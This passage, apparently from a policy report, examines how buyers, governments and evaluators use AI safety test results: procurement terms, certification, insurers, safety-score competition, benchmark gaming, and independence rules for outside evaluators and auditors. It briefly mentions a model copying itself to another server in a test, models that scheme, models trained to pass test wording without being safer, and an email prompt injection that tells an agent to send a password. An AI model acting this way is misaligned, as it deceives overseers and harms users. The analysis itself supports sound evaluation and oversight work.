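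Newsom moved closer to outside testing in September 2026, when he signed laws on independent verification organizations and AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Those laws are separate from the purchasing order.

### One purchase from tender to contract

A hypothetical purchase shows where a safety result can make a difference. Suppose the US Department of Energy wants a chatbot to answer homeowners' questions about insulation grants. In its *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the department told its contracting officers and programme staff to build the requirements of M-26-04 into their planning and tenders, so questions about testing come up before any vendor has bid.

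Because the public will use the chatbot, the staff ask for bias tests as well as the usual documents. Two vendors bid, and each tests its chatbot on its own set of prompt pairs. The first reports unequal treatment in 3% of pairs and the second in 8%. The department cannot tell from these figures which chatbot is less biased, since the second vendor may just have written harder prompts.

Even if the figures were comparable, the better one might not help the first vendor win. Under the memo, agencies use vendors' disclosures mainly to decide whether a model complies. Vought explains in a footnote that agencies may also use them to compare offers if the tender includes relevant evaluation factors. If the staff made test results a factor when they wrote the tender, before anyone had seen a score, the 3% could outweigh a higher price. Otherwise, both vendors may just count as compliant, and the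 second could win by being cheaper.

Suppose the second vendor wins a $400,000 order under a GSA contract that includes the new clause. The department can now test the chatbot with its own instructions and grant documents loaded. This may be the first test of the product that homeowners will use. If the chatbot invents eligibility rules in 27 of 300 conversations, the department can suspend it the same day.

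By then, however, the department has trained its staff and announced the service, and it would have to run the tender again. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, so the vendor would owe at most $100,000 of those costs and the department would have to pay the rest. Buyers get the best evidence when acting on it has become expensive, which is a good reason to ask bidders for a trial version before the award.

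### What private buyers ask for

A private company can write similar terms into a contract, but it may struggle to get a large developer to sign them. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that companies borrow the structure of GSA's clause when they renew with a vendor, "without assuming GSA's bargaining power". The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests that the buyer runs. From notice alone, the bank in the earlier examples would learn when its assistant's model will disappear, but not whether the replacement gives away account details more easily.

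Most companies start with a security questionnaire, which the buyer sends and the vendor answers about itself. "Do you red-team your models?" is a poor question, because a vendor that found 500 serious flaws and a vendor that found none can both answer yes. The buyer would do better to ask which version the testers attacked, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, how many harmless requests the same version refused, and who paid for the testing.

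#### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Vendors often answer such questions with a certificate, which saves them from repeating the same explanation to each customer. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company seeking certification hires a certification body, whose auditors check that the company has policies, assigns responsibility for risks, assesses those risks and corrects problems it finds.

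The certificate means the auditors found that this management system met the standard at the time of the audit, not that a particular model resists jailbreaks or even did well on the company's own tests. A developer could have an excellent procedure for recording test results and still have a chatbot that fails 30% of the time. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products or offices, so the bank should check that the stated scope includes the service it is about to buy.

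The certificate still gives a buyer evidence about the company's process for testing and fixing models, which a benchmark cannot. Developers replace models every few months, and a score for the old model is weak evidence about the new one. A company whose process works is more likely to catch problems in the next version too.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, introduced it in 2025. It combines an audit of the vendor's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent. The certificate therefore depends partly on how the agent behaved under attack, but it covers only the configuration and attacks that the testers tried. If the bank later gives the agent access to its payments system, the tests will not have covered that configuration.

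The vendor pays for both kinds of certificate, and an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. A buyer can reduce this problem by asking for the full test report, which shows how hard the testers tried.

#### Insurers and consultancies

An insurer has a stronger incentive than most testers to estimate risk accurately. If it covers vendors for $1 million each against losses caused by their agents, and its tests suggest a 2% chance of a claim per year, it needs about $20,000 a year from each vendor to cover claims. If the tests were too lenient and the true chance is 6%, the insurer will lose an average of $40,000 a year on each policy sold at that price.

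That incentive works only for losses the insurer has agreed to cover. If the policy excludes cyberattacks, the insurer loses nothing when its tests miss that risk. It also doesn't pay for losses above the $1 million limit, however large they are. Insurance is therefore more promising as a check on leaked account details than on the catastrophic misuse that developers discuss in their system cards. A firm that sells both the certificate and the policy also has a reason to pass many customers, though lenient certification would cost it money in claims later.

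The bank could also hire a consultancy to test the assistant. The consultancy would work for the bank and could test the finished product with the bank's filters and data attached, which a public leaderboard cannot do. The consultancy's interests may still differ from the bank's if it hopes to earn a larger fee for installing the system. The bank can avoid this conflict by hiring one firm to test and another to install.

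### US government tests of Chinese models

Governments also use safety results to influence what others buy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its jailbreak test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 as part of a broader evaluation it published in September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks.

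The center also tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents through prompt injection, for instance with an email containing an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. Buyers need the underlying rates to interpret this ratio, because 6% versus 0.5% and 60% versus 5% are both twelvefold differences, and a company might tolerate the first.

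The center found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation as the cheap option. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

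Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the center, drew purchasing advice from the report, saying it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The advice about "foreign AI" goes well beyond the results. The center had tested only one Chinese company's models, while "foreign AI" also includes models from France or Canada. The tests also don't show that a company using DeepSeek to summarise public documents on its own servers is in danger. The agent hijacking result is a strong reason not to let R1-0528 read untrusted email while it has access to passwords, which is useful but much narrower advice.

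The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so critics can fairly object that it had a stake in which models did best. That interest shows most clearly in the choice of questions. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and a neutral designer might also have tested every model for American official narratives. The choice of rival models matters too, because part of the security gap may come from filters, as in Artificial Analysis' index, and a buyer can add filters to an open-weight model.

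But the center's interest in the outcome does not make its jailbreak result wrong. The result agreed with Cisco's earlier finding, and because DeepSeek publishes its weights, anyone who doubts the center can download the same model and attack it. Anyone checking a result for a closed American model has to use the developer's service, where the developer can change the model or its filters. The security findings therefore deserve more trust than the advice, at least for the versions tested. DeepSeek has since released newer models, and a buyer in December 2026 should not assume that they share R1-0528's weaknesses.

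For federal buyers, test results may matter less than where a model comes from. GSA's final clause contains requirements on foreign control. Prime contractors need not pass these requirements down to subcontractors for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data, but open-weight models get no such exception, as Will reported. DeepSeek publishes its weights but not its training data, so its models would not qualify for the exception even if they scored better on agent hijacking.

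### Alarming results as publicity

Lutnick used poor results to argue against buying a rival's product. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries about results that sound alarming but help sell the tested product. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, he argues that such results weaken evaluations as policy instruments, meaning tests whose results could decide what developers must do, for example as a condition of release.

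He argues that frightening findings about what a model can do attract attention from journalists, founders and social media, and that a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves 50% of the time. This puts pressure on evaluators to look for dramatic capabilities. Careful work on a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do without special encouragement, gets less notice.

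Developers also benefit from headlines about dangerous capabilities. A finding that a model could help with serious cyberattacks implies that it is very good at programming, and a finding that it can scheme supports a developer's claim to be approaching human-level AI. Leicht thinks developers can amplify such findings through the access they give evaluators and what they feature in their system cards. He worries that politicians will come to see evaluations as part of the labs' publicity and stop trusting them as a basis for rules, though he does not accuse evaluators of faking anything.

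Many results allow two opposite readings. Suppose a model copies itself to another server in a test after testers told it to pursue its goal at any cost. People who already feared such behaviour will say that the model can do it, while sceptics will say that the testers asked for it. Both views are reasonable, since real users also give models reckless instructions. But if a legislator wants to set a threshold for "too dangerous to release", the two sides will disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

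The most troubling part of Leicht's argument is that developers usually release the model anyway. If the results revealed serious present danger, evaluators should have demanded that the release stop. If they revealed only a worrying trend, the dramatic presentation was misleading and will make later warnings easier to dismiss. When he wrote, Leicht believed the results showed only a trend. He imagined opponents of regulation recalling that evaluators had worried about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that nothing terrible had followed.

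Alarming results now sometimes change what developers release, which is a good reply to the claim that they are only publicity. Anthropic, for example, had Fable 5 pass some hacking and biology requests to a weaker model, so customers who wanted the full model for that work got something worse. A company that cared only about publicity would have advertised the danger and sold everyone the full model. A finding's publicity value also has no bearing on whether it is true. A bank's security team and a regulator both need to know how well a model can hack, even if the developer is eager to publicize the result.

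This reply answers the charge of inaction better than it answers the suspicion. Anthropic chose both the threshold and the response, so a doubtful politician could still see the restriction as part of the marketing. As Leicht might have predicted, the strongest recent political reaction came only after real break-ins, not from test results alone. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, Newsom cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He asked for advice on whether outsiders should work inside the largest developers' labs and verify the risk assessments those companies must already file.

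He proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, attach a recommendation to each set of results, on a scale from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". The recommendation would also state whether the finding concerns the present model or the direction of the technology. Developers would find it harder to advertise a frightening hacking score if the same page carried a recommendation against releasing the model, and others could check the record of evaluators who raised false alarms.

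Purchasing officers could adopt part of this without waiting for a law. The Department of Energy could state in its tender that it will reject any chatbot that fails more than a set share of the department's own tests. Bidders would then know the consequence of a bad result before testing began, and a frightening score would lose them the sale.

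## The cases for and against competing on safety scores

A tender that rejects any chatbot whose failure rate exceeds a set limit gives vendors a reason to compete on safety. Supporters think this competition could make AI products safer without waiting for legislation. Critics expect it to improve scores much more than it improves the products.

### The race to the top

The best-known argument for competition comes from Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. Anthropic wants a situation in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and adds that "the market agrees".

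One argument for competing on safety scores is that buyers cannot inspect a model for themselves. Forum AI, which works on AI evaluations, compares a user looking for bias in a chatbot to someone "trying to judge meat quality through a sealed can" in *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, its essay about American meatpacking before the food law of 1906. If clean and dirty meat look the same in the can, an honest packer struggles to charge more for clean meat. A developer that pays for better safeguards also struggles to charge more for them if buyers cannot see the difference. FAR.AI complained in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor rather than a rival's.

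The next premise is that buyers will reward the safer model once they can identify it. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025). She compared publishing a model's limits and jailbreaks to a carmaker releasing crash-test studies. Some buyers do seek safer models. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) quoted a Salesforce manager who said that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. But Kahn also reported that Anthropic was winning business customers largely because its models were better at useful work, especially coding. Safety may matter mainly when buyers are choosing between models of similar ability.

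Finally, developers must respond by investing in safety. People who publish rankings are counting on this. Artificial Analysis hopes its safety index will set a baseline for the industry to build on, and FAR.AI wants to "turn security into a race worth winning". *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposed grading companies' safety policies from A to F, also aimed to "promote a race to the top". The Future of Life Institute tells each company how to raise its next grade "with relatively modest effort". For example, it advised OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, which would be a real change even if OpenAI made it only for the grade.

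Some evidence suggests that companies respond to safety rankings. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth place in the institute's latest index, and the institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework. However, Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may have influenced them more than the ranking did.

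### What crash ratings changed

Amodei's comparison with cars is useful because researchers can check crash ratings against deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, rates vehicles as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. By 2012 most models did well in its existing frontal test. But IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these well-rated cars were "small overlap" crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. The existing test did not cover these crashes, and IIHS added one for them in 2012.

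Carmakers improved their structures and airbags, and most vehicles soon earned good ratings, according to *About our tests*, a page from the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could have been due to chance. IIHS was judging its own test, but the insurers who fund it pay out when people get hurt, so they have little to gain from a rating that doesn't work.

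IIHS then ran the same crash on the passenger side, at 40 mph, with seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only the 2016 Hyundai Tucson performed at a good level. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the passenger's side crumpled substantially more than the driver's side had. IIHS concluded in *Small overlap gap* that their makers had probably strengthened only the driver's side, using changes too small to see, such as a few extra millimetres of metal.

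Carmakers improved passenger-side crash protection once they expected IIHS to test it. When IIHS published its passenger-side ratings in 2017, none of the vehicles had a structure rated poor or marginal, according to *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017). "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," said Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who had led the earlier study.

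This history is good evidence that companies will compete for a rating and that the competition can save lives. It also suggests that companies will design for what the test measures and may neglect what falls just outside it. The ratings worked partly because an organisation independent of the carmakers chose the test and kept extending it.

The precedent from cars is weaker for AI. To pass a crash test, a carmaker has to strengthen the car, which also protects the driver on the road. An AI developer can train a model to refuse a test's particular wording but still answer the same request phrased differently. IIHS could also compare its ratings with official records of deaths, whereas nobody keeps an equally complete record of harms from each AI model.

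Buyers also have a different stake in AI safety than in car safety. Someone who buys a safer car protects themselves and their family, while a bank that buys a model that refuses to help with nerve gas mostly protects strangers, and may not pay extra to do so. Competition on safety scores therefore looks more promising for preventing leaks of account details, which hurt the bank itself, than for preventing help with chemical weapons.

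### A sales measure becomes a target

Critics begin with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A good measure tends to become less reliable when people have a reason to raise it. If a safety score helps sell a model, the developer will look for the easiest way to raise the score, which may not be to make the model safer.

In *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described two easy ways to raise a safety score. Developers can train a model on the test's own data, which the institute compared to seeing the exam paper before the exam, or they can choose favourable tests. The institute based its findings on published research and interviews with 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society.

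In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that 60% of its general ability index now relied on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot train on. Yet the safety index it launched five weeks later relies mostly on public tests. The firm has protected its ability index better than its safety index against developers training on the tests, even though both indexes help to sell models.

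#### The seller picks the test

In a keynote in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises outside testing of AI, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), she thought this could bias the results and make them hard to apply beyond the setting where the company ran the test.

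Forum AI gives an example from medicine. In 1937 more than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a chemical similar to antifreeze. The manufacturer could have advertised excellent results on every test it ran, because it had tested the product for appearance, fragrance and flavour but not for safety.

But Forum AI also thinks certification by independent private bodies would help responsible companies stand out from their rivals. It works on evaluations itself, so it might well profit from such a system. Still, its proposal shows that someone can accept Chowdhury's objection and want companies to compete, as long as somebody else chooses the test.

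That has become more common since 2024. When the Ada Lovelace Institute did its research, testing was voluntary, and the institute thought existing tests seemed designed for corporate needs or academic curiosity rather than for the public or regulators. Outside trackers now rank released models without asking the developers to choose the questions. California has passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information, as Fortune (2025) reported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found more safety benchmarks and government institutes in more countries, but judged that progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI. Chowdhury's complaint no longer describes public rankings, but it still fits much of what developers publish in their own system cards.

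Interviewees also told the institute that evaluations did not always change what companies released, though the limits on Fable 5 show that they now sometimes do.

#### Silence about bad results

Critics also think a developer loses nothing by withholding a bad result. Economists' standard reply is that if buyers assume the worst about any missing score, a developer with a fairly good result will publish it to avoid that suspicion. The developer with the next best result then looks worse by staying silent, so it publishes too, and so on until only the developer with the worst result has no reason to publish.

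This reasoning works only if buyers know which results exist. Most leading models lack scores on most of the safety benchmarks that HELM Safety counted, and a buyer cannot tell whether a missing score means the model did badly or nobody ran the test. A short list of tests that every developer must report would make a missing score much more suspicious.

Airlines decided it was better not to mention safety in their advertising. According to Fortune (2026), they avoided showing mountains, night flying or large bodies of water because each might make people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it promoted its security during a wave of hijacking and bombing threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert cited by Fortune believes that the rest of the industry then gave up the word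 "safe" for good. The magazine advised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "stating a fear about yourself is worse than saying nothing".

If that is right, a developer that publishes frank safety results may lose customers to one that publishes none. But flying became extremely safe without airlines advertising their safety against each other, largely because regulators could ground aircraft. So competition is not the only way to make a dangerous technology safer, and it may not be the most important one.

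### Competition and the least safe developer

Even successful competition might leave the least safe products on sale. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler agrees in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that competitive pressure leads to some improvements, but he distinguishes "creating pressure to be safer" from "making sure nobody acts unsafely". He points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. He wants to combine the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning requirements that bind every leading developer. As far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that the race would be enough by itself.

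FAR.AI's results show why the developer with the weakest safeguards matters. Its testers estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000 to find a reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one existed, but only $58 to find one that worked on Grok 4.5 across every area they tested. A criminal who can use any of these models will choose Grok. If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Fable 5, it might win customers, but this criminal would still need only $58 to break Grok. FAR.AI published a minimum standard alongside its ranking in response to this problem.

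Competition can also weaken safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and three rivals weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development, and that some of them made the remaining commitment depend on what competitors did. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, who campaigns for regulation, blames the lack of it for letting competition override precautions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a similar pressure from inside the company. "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," he said in a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2026), adding that Anthropic's safety work made things even harder.

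That remark counts against the claim that the market agrees, because if customers fully repaid what Anthropic spent on safety, the spending would relieve the commercial pressure. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the document Anthropic wrote for investors before its shares went on sale played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company that expected investors to see safety as a source of profit would have had less reason to do that.

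Buyers may still care about safety, and some safety work probably pays for itself, particularly where it also makes a model more reliable. A race to the top can be expected to produce that work, but not the safety work that doesn't pay for itself.

### Two vendors and one ranking

An invented example shows when competition would favour real safety. Finch and Marlow sell similar assistants to banks, and each can afford one project before its next release. One project costs $3 million and closes the gaps that let fraudsters extract account details. The other costs $1 million and protects nobody, because it only trains the assistant to do well on questions like those in a popular public test.

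Banks look at the ranking, but they also care about price and features, so the vendor that ranks first earns $14 million from new contracts and the other earns $6 million. If both choose the same project, they tie and earn $10 million each. The table shows their profits after paying for the project, in millions of dollars, with Finch's first.

| Finch's project | Marlow's project | If score work always wins the ranking | If safety work always wins the ranking |
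|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |
| Safety | Score | 3 and 13 | 11 and 5 |
| Score | Safety | 13 and 3 | 5 and 11 |
| Score | Score | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |

Suppose the test is so easy to game that working on the score always beats working on safety. If Marlow works on safety, Finch makes $13 million by working on its score and $7 million by working on safety too. If Marlow works on its score, Finch makes $9 million by working on its own score and $3 million by working on safety. Finch should therefore work on its score whatever Marlow does, and the same reasoning applies to Marlow. Both assistants then score higher but are as easy to rob as before.

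If the test always ranks the safer assistant first, working on safety becomes each vendor's best choice. Finch makes $7 million rather than $5 million by working on safety if Marlow does too, and $11 million rather than $9 million if Marlow does not. Both vendors therefore work on safety and make $7 million each. They would have made $9 million each if the test were easy to game and both had worked on their scores, so they both benefit from such a test. This is a good reason to be careful about how much influence vendors have over a benchmark, even when they are rivals.

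Real tests fall somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that safety work beats score work in the ranking, and let p be the chance that someone exposes a vendor that sold a gamed score as evidence of safety. Exposure costs that vendor $12 million in refunds and fines, and for simplicity its rival gains nothing from it. If Marlow works on safety, Finch makes 7 by doing the same and can expect 13 − 8q − 12p from score work. Safety pays better when

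8q + 12p > 6.

The condition is the same if Marlow works on its score, because Finch then compares 3 + 8q with 9 − 12p. When score work always wins the ranking (q = 0), safety work is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. When score work wins half the time (q = 0.5), a chance of about 17% is enough. Above q = 0.75, the vendors work on safety even if nobody exposes misleading claims. A better test can therefore partly make up for a lower chance of exposure, and vice versa.

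The banks also have to care about safety. Suppose most banks chose on price, so that first place earned $11 million and second place $9 million. Even with a perfect ranking, each vendor would be $1 million better off working on its score, unless the chance of exposure was above about 8%. The argument for a race to the top therefore depends on buyers who will move a good deal of money for safety, which is hard to reconcile with Kahn's report that performance drives most sales.

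### Four questions that divide the two sides

Supporters and critics could both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about the real values of q and p, and about what determines them.

- Do scores track safety? Supporters think a good test mostly rewards real protection, while critics think developers can raise a score in cheaper ways. Part of the dispute is about whether safety scores measure anything beyond general capability, which researchers have tried to settle by measuring how closely the two move together.
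- Do funding and personal ties bias findings? An evaluator that wants a developer's next contract might choose an easier test or read an unclear result kindly, which would lower q. Evidence from medicine and pollution audits bears on how large such effects can be.
- Can evaluators see and publish enough? An outsider who tests only the public version of a model may miss the gaming, and one who needs the developer's permission to publish may find it and be unable to tell buyers. Either problem lowers p.
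- Does anyone punish misleading claims? In the example, exposure costs $12 million. If the real cost is a bad week in the press, a vendor can game its score, get caught and still come out ahead.

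## The case for independence through published rules and contract terms

Developers decide who gets access to more than the public version of a model, so many evaluators have concluded that they must work closely with the companies they test. They argue that readers can still trust their findings if the terms of the work are strict and public. METR takes this view. So do Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, and the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs.

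*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for this kind of independence. It argues that developers have good reasons to keep many safety details secret, and that most people would need an expert to interpret those details anyway. Publishing everything would therefore not solve the problem, and neither would trusting companies that are "checking their own homework". The paper instead proposes that an outside expert see the secret material and publish a conclusion, much as a financial auditor reads a company's books and signs an opinion that investors rely on.

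Published terms show who had the power, or a reason, to distort a conclusion that readers can't check themselves. If a report on a model's bioweapons safeguards leaves out the attacks that worked, a buyer can't rerun them. But the buyer can still learn from the published terms whether the developer paid for the report, owned part of the testing firm or cut a paragraph.

### The requirements of AEF-1

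The Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It combines numbered requirements with a checklist that evaluators fill in for a particular evaluation.

Under Requirement 2.2, the system provider (the company whose system is being tested) must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer's own subsidiary would fail, however careful its work was. A firm that only charges the developer a fee probably passes, since Transluce wrote its conflict policy to be consistent with AEF-1 and that policy allows paid evaluations. Cases in between are harder to judge. For example, a developer that owns no shares in a small firm but supplies 80% of its income could put it out of business by leaving.

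Under requirement 2.3, an evaluator must publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations. Under requirement 2.4, it must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest" for the specific evaluation, including any equity that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

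Suppose Marlow, one of the two invented vendors from the previous section, owns 10% of a firm that tests Finch's assistant and finds serious flaws. The evaluation satisfies requirement 2.2, because Finch has no control over the firm. But the firm must disclose Marlow's stake, and banks can then decide whether to give the bad result less weight or ask someone else to repeat the test.

Apart from the rule on control, these requirements rely on disclosure more than prohibition. That suits a small field in which many people able to test advanced models have worked for a company that builds them, or may want to. The drawback is that readers must decide for themselves how to use the information. A purchasing officer who learns that a rival developer owns a tenth of the testing firm gets no guidance on how far to discount the firm's findings.

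### How evaluators have used the standard

Three evaluators adopted AEF-1 early, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce used it to evaluate how models behave in conversations about mental health, and METR used it for a May 2026 report on frontier risks. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, has written principles that expand on AEF-1. SecureBio says it follows them in every model assessment, most recently in its pre-release work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also answered the checklist's employment question in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

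An evaluator can adopt a conflict policy without asking any developer. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, is a detailed example. Transluce refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. As an organisation, it holds no equity in AI developers. It may accept developers' money, including for evaluations, but each year it must publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees (38% in 2025, all of it donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI).

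If a developer pays for an evaluation, Transluce will disclose the payment and require the developer to disclose it too, even when the developer uses the result to satisfy a regulator. The developer's disclosure may matter more, because buyers are more likely to read the developer's summary than Transluce's report. Transluce also discloses free computing credits in the research that used them. At its last update, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations, so its payment rules were untested.

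Transluce removes people from an evaluation if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. In less serious cases, it may instead check the person's work more closely.

Under these definitions, a donor counts as a "developer employee" only if the developer employed them when they gave the money. Someone who donated the proceeds of their Anthropic shares the day after leaving the company would not add to the 38%, although their money came from the same source as a current employee's and they may still own more shares.

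### Conditions for embedded evaluators

AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for evaluators to work inside developers, the Forum published an open letter on how this should happen. More than 100 people had signed when it appeared and more than 200 have signed since, all in a personal capacity. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

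1. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact material only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
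4. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions. They need some protection from lawsuits, and funding that they can count on after a bad report.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers or other outsiders.

Signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Rumman Chowdhury, who had complained in 2024 that companies grade themselves. The heads of Artificial Analysis and FAR.AI also signed, as did a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Some signatories would gain work if every developer had to embed several evaluators, which is a reason to scrutinise the second condition. However, a developer would find it harder to charm or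 pressure four organisations than one.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company wrote that there were "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. AEF-1 was nine months old by then, but Anthropic's claim had some merit because the Forum itself offered AEF-1 only as an example to build on.

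A month later, Anthropic published its own test in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This differs from the Forum's condition because an evaluator can do a lot of business with a developer without depending on it. For example, a consultancy with revenue of $50 billion a year might earn $300 million of it by installing one developer's models for clients. It would pass a test of dependence, because it could easily survive losing 0.6% of its revenue. But $300 million is surely "significant commercial business", and the partner in charge of that account would not want a harsh report on the developer.

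The Forum's condition has the opposite weakness, because the letter restricts *other* business with the developer but not evaluation fees. A nonprofit with a budget of $2 million could take half of it from one developer in such fees without breaking the rule, and would then badly need the next contract. A sensible contract would include both tests. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the Forum's condition depends on how much of that work it does with Anthropic.

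Contracts can also give developers broader rights to redact a report before publication than the letter allows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, which goes much further than the letter's limits. In return, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed.

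### Assurance levels, cooling-off periods and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that demand more than an evaluation with good contract terms. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

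The proposal has 48 authors, who do not necessarily all endorse every claim. They include staff of METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. As with the letter, some of them work for organisations that could sell or carry out the audits. But the scheme would also make auditors' work harder, which counts in its favour.

Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine more of the company. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for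 the leading ones. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

These levels could help a buyer who reads "independently tested" in a launch post. At present that phrase could describe two days with the public chatbot or two months inside the company. A buyer who read "audited at AAL-1" would know that the auditor had relied heavily on the company's word, which few companies would choose to state in their advertising.

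The authors also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically once a key assumption stops being true. For example, if the bank's supplier replaced the model behind its assistant, the supplier could no longer cite an audit of the old model. The authors warn that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Shopping can mislead buyers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If the developer can commission all five and publish whichever report it likes, the chance that it gets at least one clean report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A standard term requiring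 the developer to publish every audit it started would stop it from publishing only the favourable ones.

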